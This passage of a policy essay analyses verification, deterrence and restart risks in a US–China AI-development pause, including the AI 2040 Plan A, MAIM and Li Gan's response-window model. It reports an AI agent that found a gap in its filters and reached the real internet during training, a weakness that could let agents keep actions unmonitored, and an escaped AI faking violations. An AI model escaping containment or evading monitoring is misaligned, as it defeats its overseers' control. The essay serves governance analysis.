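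A government can escape this problem if it has time to check. Suppose its inspectors would detect a breakout nine times in ten. If they find nothing, its estimate of the chance of a breakout falls from 49 percent to about 9 percent. The rule that lets a suspected government block a challenge inspection is therefore a serious weakness. The permanent inspectors might be able to check declared sites, but elsewhere the rival would have to guess why the government had refused.

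A government's starting estimate matters just as much. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, it might put the chance of a breakout at 20 percent before seeing any sign of one. The more common sign, which raised the estimate to 14 percent in quiet times, would then raise it to 43 percent, above the threshold. So the government could ignore a company's routine change one month and take the same kind of change for the start of a race the next.

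Several weak signs can also add up. If a rival saw three separate signs, each as common in innocent months as the first one, its estimate would rise from 5 percent to 14, then 32, then 59. But this calculation assumes the signs are independent of each other in innocent months. A credible threat of sabotage could lead a government to post guards, restrict visitors and move work between sites in one day. An analyst who treated these as three separate signs would be counting the same evidence three times.

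Finke notes that if an agreement had a fixed expiry date and AI developers expected it to lapse, they could use the last months to prepare for faster development. Hiring researchers and moving chips would then be normal, and so weaker evidence of a breakout. The rival might still worry, because the companies would be closer to restarting.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped and restarted its own most advanced AI work in the autumn of 2026, though no country has stopped and restarted AI development under a treaty. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run was practicing searches on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the real internet and reached a public chatbot service. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most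 capable models and any use of them that involved tools. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to Reuters. It had no treaty obligation to announce the restart sooner, but a rival that relied only on its public statements could have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in force.

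The power meters might not have shown much either. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes "high-compute red-teaming," in which the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. Reuters' account suggests that much of this took place before training resumed. If so, some of the company's chips were running its strongest models while training was paused, and an outsider could easily have mistaken the safety tests for training.

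Even invited outsiders had to take some things on trust. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified this. A hostile government would presumably want stronger evidence than a company's statement.

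The eleven days are a poor guide to how long a national restart would take. OpenAI still had its staff, chips and latest weights, so it had nothing to rebuild. After years under a treaty, the researchers would have found other work and many of the chips would be worn out or obsolete. But OpenAI also spent at least part of the pause on safety checks that a frightened government might skip, which would shorten a restart. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. A government that believed its rival was weeks ahead would be tempted to put off that documentation until after training had resumed.

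Stopping can be much faster than restarting. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that in November OpenAI described a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A national program could presumably stop as quickly, which would make it easier to call off than Russia's mobilization of 1914. But its rival would still need proof that it had stopped, and the government would keep whatever the training had already added to the weights. Inspectors would have to secure or destroy those weights to return both sides to where they started.

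A company's pause differs from a treaty crisis mainly in what the rivals do. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, its competitor Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. OpenAI risked falling behind, but it did not have to fear that Anthropic would treat the restart as grounds for an attack, so it could stop whenever it was unsure. Under the monitoring procedures OpenAI announced that month, staff have 30 minutes to show that a safety alert is a false alarm, and they must pause the training run immediately if they cannot (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). A government with an unexplained alert about its rival would feel pressure to act before it had an explanation, because waiting might put it further behind.

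## The AI 2040 plan to destroy a violator's computers

A government that thinks its rival has secretly restarted AI development can restart too or try to stop the rival. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its recommended policy, Plan A, relies on stopping the rival. Each country could destroy nearly all of the other's newer AI chips if the agreement broke down. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction," after the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

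A government that expects to lose its computers for breaking the deal has less to gain from moving first. But its rival might have only days or hours to decide whether an ambiguous alarm justifies wrecking both economies.

### More chips, slower software

The group mainly wants to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. Plan A is looser than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Companies could keep training better models, up to a ceiling that the two governments would raise together, and most of the improvement would come from adding chips. Researchers could look for better algorithms, but they would have to publish them, and an international Consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use.

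Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, outlines the controls in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. The group estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. In the mid-2030s, both countries would pause development at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make more capable AI safe.

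Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, explained the preference for chips over algorithms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He said a bigger model of a familiar kind is probably only slightly riskier than the last one, but existing safety methods may fail on a new kind of model. Spare chips would also let companies use a safer method even if it needed ten times as much computation. Finally, governments can destroy chips, which isn't possible with an algorithm once it has been invented.

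The drawback is that the chips would still be there if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo's own example is a race that would have taken a year in 2029 but might take a month in 2033. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman cites the group's estimate of a 48 percent chance that the agreement would fail or become seriously impaired within ten years.

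### Data centers as hostages

Kokotajlo describes two ways to make the new chips easy to destroy, and would use both. In one, each American chip would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and each Chinese chip would need one from the United States. In the other, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. In a conflict, each country could easily seize the other's data centers near its border, and their owners would presumably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo would accept any willing host countries in place of Mongolia and Canada.

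Each side would keep a reserve in "cold storage," out of the other's reach, with about as much compute as it had before the deal. If the deal collapsed, both countries would have roughly the hardware they started with. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that Plan A could work without this fail-safe but would be riskier. If the deal broke down in a crisis over Taiwan, he thought, frightened governments might well fire missiles at each other's data centers anyway. Many of those data centers are in places like Northern Virginia, just outside Washington. He hopes losing chips in Mongolia would be less likely to start a world war than strikes there.

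A small calculation shows how the threat should work. Suppose that a successful breakout is worth 100 to the violator and that losing its new data centers costs it 100. (These numbers are illustrative, like those in the other examples below.) If q is the chance that the rival destroys the data centers in time, breaking the deal pays only when

(1 − q) × 100 > q × 100,

which means when q is below 50 percent. The rival has to notice the violation, be able to act on it, and choose to act. If each of these is 80 percent likely, q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, which is barely enough. If the rival is only 40 percent likely to go through with it, q drops to about 26 percent and the violator can expect to gain.

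### Dry tinder

The most detailed criticism of the plan, Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, questions all three of those steps. Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds enormous structures out of dry wood to study the fire.

The AI Futures Project expects compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033. Three years at that rate multiply compute by 10^2.1, or roughly 100. Forethought then adds one more year at that rate and six slower years, which together multiply compute by roughly 100 again by 2040. Forethought also uses the group's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An intelligence explosion after a collapse in 2033 would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25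 times faster than one after a collapse in 2030. After a collapse in 2040, it would be 5^4 = 625 times faster, which Forethought rounds to 600.

Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, that ten times the compute would give about three times the speed and a hundred times the compute would give ten times the speed. Extending his figure to 2040 gives a factor of 100.

| Year of collapse | Compute compared with 2030 | Time for a year's progress, using Forethought's figures | Time for a year's progress, using Kokotajlo's |
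|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days | About 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | Less than 4 days |

The figures in both columns hold only if more chips speed up every step of the work. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take the same time however many chips there are. An experiment that needs a week to show its result, for example, would still take a week. If a tenth of the year's work could not go any faster, the 14 hours would become about 37 days, because that tenth alone takes more than 36. Nobody knows how large the fraction would be, and a government trying to protect itself could hardly count on it being large.

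The danger comes from algorithms as well as chips. The Consortium's list of banned algorithms would be public, so a violator could start using all of them at once, and would still know them after its data centers were destroyed. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try. Forethought adds that the danger matters less to someone who already expects disaster. If an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse, but if the risk would otherwise have been 10 percent, Plan A might raise it a great deal.

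### Noticing a violation

Forethought worries that even a few days' delay in detection could defeat the plan. The violator might already have finished, or it might copy its new weights and algorithms elsewhere just before losing the data centers, and so start the next race with a lead. It might also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Forethought suggests building all AI models to refuse such work, but concedes that this is awkward because people trying to strengthen the equipment need to look for the same flaws.

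Kokotajlo proposes publishing the activity of every research data center as it happens. If an auditor visits only once a month, a company has a month between visits to misbehave, and a few government inspectors might not recognize dangerous training that a company presented as safety research. Rival companies and foreign governments could all check live public logs, and the rivals would have a motive to complain. Publishing the logs is a good way to catch a violator that disguises its work, but it is less effective against one that has tampered with the equipment, since the public would see only the data that equipment produced.

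Even with perfect logs, the two countries could disagree about what counts as a violation. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think the work is acceptable, but American experts think it would undermine the safety tests. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

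The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." Its author points out that the plan describes how to inspect chips and how to destroy them, but includes no procedure for settling a dispute between those two steps. In nuclear deterrence, radar stations can show both sides whether missiles are in the air, whereas the equivalent warning in AI would come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

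Kokotajlo replied that his group would welcome a better procedure, and that inspection plus the threat of destruction would still be better than neither. He may be right, but the missing procedure matters most in a crisis. In July 1914 the German army had fairly good reports of Russia's early measures, but leaders in Berlin still could not agree on whether Russia was bluffing.

### Reaching the chips in time

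A government that was sure of a violation would still have to destroy the right machines quickly. Forethought suggests that the violator could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and fly in troops to defend its data centers. It proposes keeping each country's forces well away from that country's own data centers.

The designers of the coded messages would also have to decide how long a chip could run before it needed a new message. If the interval were a day and AI progress were 25 times as fast as in 2030, a violator could gain 25 days' worth of progress at the 2030 pace after the messages stopped. At 600 times the 2030 pace, it could gain as much in an hour. An interval of a few minutes would limit this gain, but then a damaged cable could shut down an economy.

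Seizing the buildings, the cruder method, has a worrying precedent in 1914. Chinese troops would have to enter Mongolia to reach American data centers, just as German troops had to enter Belgium to reach France. Mongolia would have agreed to host the data centers and might have agreed to the seizure in advance. But its government could change its mind, and other countries might not accept the earlier agreement as grounds for a foreign army to enter.

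A third AI power would complicate the arrangement further. Forethought expects that if Europe caught up, some European data centers would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then need China's help to stop Europe, and China and Europe together might carry out an intelligence explosion that the United States could not prevent.

### Choosing to lose both economies

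Forethought most doubts that governments would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking first, but under this plan it would protect the violator. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centers, the United States would destroy China's in return. If China joined the race instead, both countries would keep their data centers.

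China would also have its own reason to prefer racing. By 2040, Plan A would give the United States 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, a ratio of less than two to one. The compute in cold storage would still reflect the older shares, 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. If everything else were destroyed, China would have a tenth of America's compute, and the Americans might also have saved their latest weights.

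Destroying data centers would not be enough, because a violator with intact chip factories could soon replace them, and one with enough robots could replace the factories. The plan therefore makes the factories and robots easy to destroy too, in special economic zones. Carrying out the threat would by then mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift controls on its chip exports, and expects vastly stronger pressure against a step like this.

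Kokotajlo accepts the loss and considers it useful. He told 80,000 Hours that if governments lost little by destroying compute, they would threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants the loss to be so great that they would do it only to stop something worse, such as a rival about to disempower them. They would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

Kokotajlo also describes how the threat could fail. After several quiet years, a new American president favors faster AI, and some companies say they have found a safe route to superintelligence. Other governments are uneasy but think things will probably be fine, so they won't wreck the world economy to stop it. The United States calls their bluff. Kokotajlo considers even this much better than having no agreement, because the world would have had years to study the risks.

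That comparison is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting much of Forethought's criticism. The threat is most credible against a violation so blatant and frightening that almost any government would respond to it. A government that wanted to break the deal would more likely move in small steps, each with a plausible safety argument and none serious enough to justify sacrificing an economy to stop it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project itself counts Forethought's criticism among the constructive ones.

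### Is there a reward for striking first?

Despite its high cost, the plan has one advantage over the arrangements of 1914. If the United States destroyed China's data centers, China could still retaliate by stopping its messages to the American chips. Either side could therefore wait without losing its ability to retaliate, which is what Schelling wanted missiles in submarines to make possible.

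Suppose a government values its new data centers at 80 and thinks there is a probability P that its rival is about to destroy them. If it strikes first, the rival will destroy them in retaliation, so it loses 80. If it waits, its expected loss is P × 80, which is never more than 80. The government therefore has no reason to strike first, however likely it thinks an attack is.

This holds only as long as the government is sure that it could still retaliate later. The government might receive a report that the rival is flying troops to its data centers and may have found a way around the coded messages. If the government waits and the report is true, it could lose its own data centers and then the race to superintelligence. With the race worth 100, the expected loss from waiting is now P × 180, and striking becomes the better choice once P passes 80/180, or about 44 percent. The rival may have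 sent the troops because it feared an attack. Like Russia's secret measures in 1914, the troops would protect the rival against being caught unprepared and also help it to act first.

Friedman argues that such exposed data centers would create "use-it-or-lose-it pressures," unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack. He is right about the chips, but it is less clear that the same applies to the power to retaliate. A government that expected to lose its data centers within days would have little reason to keep obeying the limits on their use, because it would expect to suffer the punishment in the earlier calculation anyway. It could start the forbidden training at once and send the results to cold storage. A false rumor of an approaching strike could therefore lead to a violation that would justify the strike.

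Governments might also use the power for reasons unconnected with AI safety. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes scenarios in which China destroys both sides' compute because its economy depends less on AI chips, or an unstable American president does so on impulse. Forethought's figures suggest a preventive motive for Washington too, since destruction would restore its ten-to-one lead. Restoring that lead would do more harm to the American economy each year as it came to rely on the new data centers, so an American government that wanted the lead back would have a reason to act early.

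The power to destroy compute therefore probably makes calm periods safer. No sane government would give up its data centers over a faint suspicion, and a would-be violator could not be sure of escaping punishment. In a crisis, this safety depends on both sides staying confident in their shutdown mechanisms, but each would then have the most reason to tamper with them.

### Leaving the decision to a machine

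Forethought suggests a possible way to prevent hesitation. As the stock of chips grew, governments could program "highly reliable AI systems" to bomb data centers when they detected a violation, without waiting for a human decision. A violator could then no longer hope that a foreign president would deliberate for too long or lose the will to act. In the first calculation, the chance that the rival chooses to act would rise from perhaps 40 percent to nearly 100 percent.

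It would also remove the last chance to catch a mistake. Suppose that a machine checks for violations once a day and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over ten years, or 3,650 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 31 percent. If each country had such a machine and their errors were independent, the chance would be about 52 percent. A single false alarm would be enough to destroy both countries' data centers, because the second machine would presumably treat the attack on its own side's data centers as a violation. To keep the combined ten-year risk below 1 percent, each machine could raise no more than about one false alarm in 2,000 years.

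No one could measure such a low error rate from experience, and some errors would result from deliberate deception. A third country or a terrorist group might try to fake a violation. An AI system that had escaped human control might do the same if it had a safe place to run and was trying to cripple both governments.

The suggestion also fits badly with the rest of Plan A. In Astral Codex Ten's account, governments would hand AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons only around 2040, once they were very certain it shared their aims. Before then, people would keep even expert-level AIs in guarded data centers because nobody could fully trust them. Putting an AI in charge of bombing data centers during that time would require much of the trust that the delay is meant to build.

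Automation would be better suited to a smaller step than destruction. A machine might stop the coded messages after an alarm, while people still decided whether to destroy anything. If the chips could start again when the messages resumed, a false alarm would only interrupt service for some days. This would also fill part of the gap between diplomacy and destruction that *Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes.

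Kokotajlo could reasonably object that a government would use a shutdown that is easy to impose and reverse even in a dispute over tariffs. One remedy would be to make both countries' chips stop together, so that a government that used the shutdown would suffer from it too. The tsar was able to stop Russia's mobilization with a telephone call on 29 July because the order had not yet gone out. A temporary shutdown would give future leaders more time to reverse a decision, unless the violator had already found a way to run its chips without the messages.

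### Sabotage without an agreement

The idea of deterring AI projects by threatening their computers is older than Plan A. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence if it could sabotage the project first, either by secretly spoiling a training run or by physically attacking the data center. Each government would expect this and so would not try to gain a monopoly.

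MAIM needs no treaty, and according to Longterm Wiki, its supporters say it describes states' current situation. To make it more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Plan A takes the last two ideas much further by moving data centers abroad and publishing their research activity.

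Longterm Wiki summarizes objections from critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The objections are that rivals may not be able to see how far a project has advanced, that it is unclear what would justify an attack, that an attack could escalate into war, and that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak.

The first two objections make the third worse. A state that plans to sabotage a rival's project has to act before the project succeeds, and because it may not know when that will be, it has a reason to attack early. If the target is on the rival's soil, the rival may respond as it would to any other attack on its territory. There is a risk even with secret sabotage, which seems milder, because training runs also fail by accident and a government that expects sabotage may blame its rival for an ordinary fault. It may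 then move its next project underground, where the rival can see even less.

Plan A is safer than MAIM in most respects, because the two sides would have agreed on the rules and the targets and would have inspectors in the data centers. But MAIM avoids one of Plan A's dangers, since nobody would be building up a vast stock of chips on the assurance that someone could destroy them later.

### Building fewer chips

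Forethought prefers an alternative in which governments would ban new chip factories and data centers and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, the countries would race with roughly the chips they had when it began, and building more would take time. Deterrence would therefore depend less on anyone's willingness to destroy an economy.

This also has drawbacks. Better software leaks more easily to secret projects, and it may lead to models whose reasoning people can't read. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he found the proposal very reasonable and would be happy with it, but worried about irreversible progress and about giving up the spare computation that safer methods might need.

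Limiting chips looks like the better way to prevent a crisis. It reduces what a government stands to lose by being second, whereas Plan A lets that loss grow and relies on a threat to offset it. Forethought also points out that a limit on chips is easier to correct than a buildup. A government that began by limiting chips could allow more of them once it knew that inspection and shutdown worked. One that began by building them would have to ask its companies and citizens to give up data centers they had come to depend on, in peacetime and without a violation to justify the request.

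## How much time a government would have to respond

A limit on chips would also give governments more time to respond to a violation. If one country secretly restarts AI development, the response window is the time the other has to notice, decide what to do and act before the violator gets too far ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how long the window might be and finds that it shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply, because their stocks of chips keep growing.

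### Why the window shrinks

Gan imagines a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind, which is close to Finke's estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. At first, diffusion accounts for about four-fifths of the follower's progress.

Suppose both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly carries on. It would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has less and less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. It has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start, and own research goes at a steady speed, then

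catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

With u = 4 this is 5 × 1.61 / 4, or about 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months.

Gan then assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its speed, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A country that complies doesn't use this capacity to build better models. But a follower that breaks out after a year starts with twice the research capacity it had on the first day of the pause, and has the same gap to close.

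Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. It doesn't halve every year, because extra chips don't speed up diffusion. Someone who compared only the two countries' best models would see no change.

A fixed standard for inspectors would therefore go out of date. Being sure to find any violation within a year would be about good enough on the first day. A year later, if inspectors took ten months to find a violation, the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month.

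### What deterrence costs

To find out whether an agreement could last, Gan gives each country four possible outcomes. It can pause along with its rival (C), break out without a response from its rival (T), race against its rival (R), or wait while its rival advances (S).

In the main example, each country values survival at 1 and control over what follows at another 4, and expects half of that control unless only one side advances. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country develops more capable AI, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives

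C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better still by racing alone. Monitoring has to remove that temptation. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a violator, and w the response window in months. A violator then gets through the window unnoticed with probability e^(−mw). If it is unlucky, the other country restarts and both end up in a race worth R. Breaking out doesn't pay as long as

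e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the monitoring needed for deterrence:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

With Gan's values the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A window half as long needs twice as much monitoring.

Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains by cooperating. That gain is C − R, or 1.5. If each unit of m costs 27, each country will pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring it needs is no more than this:

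0.383 / w ≤ 0.056, which means w ≥ 6.89 months.

In this example the follower's window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
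| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

A race is worth 1.0. By month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would rather race than pay for them.

At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable on average would catch a violator in time in only 32 percent of cases. A breakout would still succeed in the other 68 percent, so a frightened government might not find this deterrence very reassuring. To cut the chance of success to 10 percent, the two countries would need ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, findings a month, which is more than three times what either would pay for.

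### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time. The proposed pause is 36 months long in every case.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| One month's delay in restarting after a finding | 14.8 |
| Two months' delay | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
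| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes cooperating more valuable. If inspectors verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe during a joint pause falls by about a third. C then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so a breakout is less tempting, each country will give up more to prevent one, and a window of 5.44 months is enough.

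The last row is the most worrying for a pair of near equals. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up. It relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the window needed to 3.45 months, so such an agreement could at least begin.

Plan A would affect the response window in two opposing ways. It includes a five-year pause and would raise China's compute from a tenth of America's to more than half by 2040. In Gan's model, even a follower that had half the leader's compute and learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months, which is already too fast at the main example's costs. But by the figures Forethought took from the plan, compute would double only about every year and a half in the later 2030s, so the window would shrink more slowly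 than Gan assumes.

If compute did not grow, the window would not shrink. This supports Forethought's preference for limiting chips, although better software could also shorten the window if a violator could use that software for research. Gan's assumption about how much extra compute speeds up research is close to Kokotajlo's. With Forethought's higher estimate, the window would shrink faster.

### What Gan takes for granted

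The date of 18.9 months depends on payoffs that Gan chose. Gan admits there is no evidence for how to value survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. The shrinking window is a firmer result because it depends only on a fixed gap and growing research capacity.

The chosen risks are also milder than those in the scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model. In that scenario, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month joint pause. A leader facing those odds would rather let the follower go ahead than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. The threat would become believable after about six months, once safety research had made a race safe enough for the leader to join. With the main example's monitoring cost, the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Forethought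 found that Plan A's threat to destroy data centers has the same credibility problem.

Gan also counts a temporary lead as decisive. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader after a year, but the leader restarts with far more research capacity and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore succeeds only if the follower can use its lead before then, as Schelling's country A could use its three weeks as the only nuclear power.

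A smaller gap is that Gan simply assumes the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that window also shrank as compute grew, the agreement could hold only until month 12.4.

### A fast answer and a false alarm

In Gan's model, a fast restart preserves the agreement because a government considering a violation expects its rival to respond quickly and so doesn't break out. Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. In 1914, by contrast, fast responses, such as Germany's to the news of Russia's general mobilization, helped bring on the war.

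Gan assumes that every finding is true, public and proof of a breakout. The 1914 report from Russia was also true, but it left unclear whether the Russian army would attack or stay behind its border. A government that detects an unexplained training run might be just as unsure of its rival's purpose, and also wrong about the run itself.

Gan leaves out false findings, saying only that they could make cooperation harder. As a rough extension of Gan's model, let f be the chance that a false alarm starts a race before the agreement ends. The gain from cooperating then falls from 1.5 to (1 − f) × 1.5, which makes a breakout more tempting and monitoring less worthwhile.

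If f is 10 percent, the window needed rises from 6.9 to 9.8 months, and the agreement can hold only until about month 8. If f is above about 16 percent, the agreement cannot start.

If the government spends a month checking each alarm before it restarts, and this cuts f from 10 percent to 1 percent, the agreement can hold until about month 14, even though the delay uses up a month of the window. If a month of checking cut f only to 8 percent, the agreement would end around month 6, sooner than with no checking. Checking is therefore worth the delay if inspectors can settle within a month whether an alarm is real. If the host country blocked the inspectors, the government would have no reason to wait.

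False alarms would probably become more common as the pause went on and the window shortened. A government would need more findings per month from the same violation, and one way to get them is to accept weaker evidence.

Gan's model also includes a race that can start without any alarm. Even when monitoring is affordable, both countries may race because each expects the other to. If a rival is certain to advance, pausing is worse than advancing too, and no affordable amount of monitoring changes that. This is the simplest form of the mobilization race. An agreement makes it possible for both countries to pause, but each government still has to believe that the other will.

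### Notice before leaving

A country could also restart openly by withdrawing from the agreement. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement was far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The members would need enough time to leave the agreement and stay ahead of that country. The fastest large AI data center so far took about four months to build, so Finke makes the notice period the same length.

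That is a third of the notice that the draft by Scher and colleagues requires. It is also short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a survey Finke cites. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons required six months' notice, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

Finke's notice period suits the case it was designed for, but it works less well if the danger comes from another member of the agreement. A government that discovered a breakout and had to wait four months before restarting would need its rival's catch-up time to be at least 10.9 months. In Gan's main example, the catch-up time is that long only until about month 4 of the pause. An agreement would therefore have to let a country respond to a proven violation without notice. Governments would then argue about what counts as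 proof, and a frightened government would be tempted to claim that its own restart was a response to a violation.

Four months is also long enough for the departing country to prepare. If the fastest builders can finish a data center in that time, the country could start training on the first legal day. Its rival would expect this and prepare too. At least both would prepare openly, which is better than Russia's half-secret measures of July 1914. The agreement could also keep its limits and inspections in force until the last day, then free every member from them at once. The Washington treaty worked somewhat like this, since one country's notice ended it for all members.

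A notice period can also give a government time to change its mind. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then reversed the decision before the notice ran out. It withdrew in 2003, so the notice period helped delay its exit by ten years but did not prevent it.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons covers the situation Schelling feared most, when war has broken out and both sides suspect each other of rearming. A country fighting a war remains bound by the treaty until the war ends, even if its withdrawal notice period has expired. No nuclear power has signed the treaty, and a government that feared defeat might well ignore this rule, but the rule would still make a wartime restart clearly illegal.

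Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The members would still have other ways out. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safe development. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

### Restarting in stages

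Finke expects governments to relax the agreement by raising the limit on training compute in steps. Inspectors would watch each step, and both countries would take it on the same terms. This would give everyone practice telling a permitted restart from a breakout.

A scheduled step also protects against cheating that goes undetected. If both countries are due to restart in four months and a violator needs five to catch up, the restart will come before it has caught up. In Gan's example, this protection begins in month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, when the remaining 4.2 months equal the follower's catch-up time. A series of short pauses, each ending in a small joint step, could give this protection throughout.

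A shorter pause leaves less time for safety research. Gan estimates that a 12-month joint pause would leave a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent for 24 months and 2.3 percent for 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from both. Governments might agree on short pauses and keep renewing them, but the restart date would no longer protect anyone if a violator expected a renewal.

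Stages might also let a government respond to an alarm without a full restart. Gan's leader devotes half of its compute to research at full speed, but it would need to devote only about 0.86 percent to keep the follower from passing it. An agreement could therefore let a country with a credible complaint use a small, declared share of its chips for research, under inspection, while investigators examined the complaint. If the alarm proved false, both countries could return to the pause, though inspectors would have to lock away any improved weights.

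This would work best for a leader facing a much weaker follower. The 0.86 percent figure is for a follower whose own research is slow, and even then it leaves the leader almost no margin. Equally matched countries would have to keep pace with each other, perhaps by moving up a step together. A joint step would also prevent a country from gaining a lead by inventing a complaint.

Governments would need to decide in advance which chips belonged to each stage, how to connect them, and how to stop again without disrupting a full restart if one became necessary. In 1914, Sazonov learned too late that partial mobilization required this kind of planning.

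### The channel between Washington and Beijing

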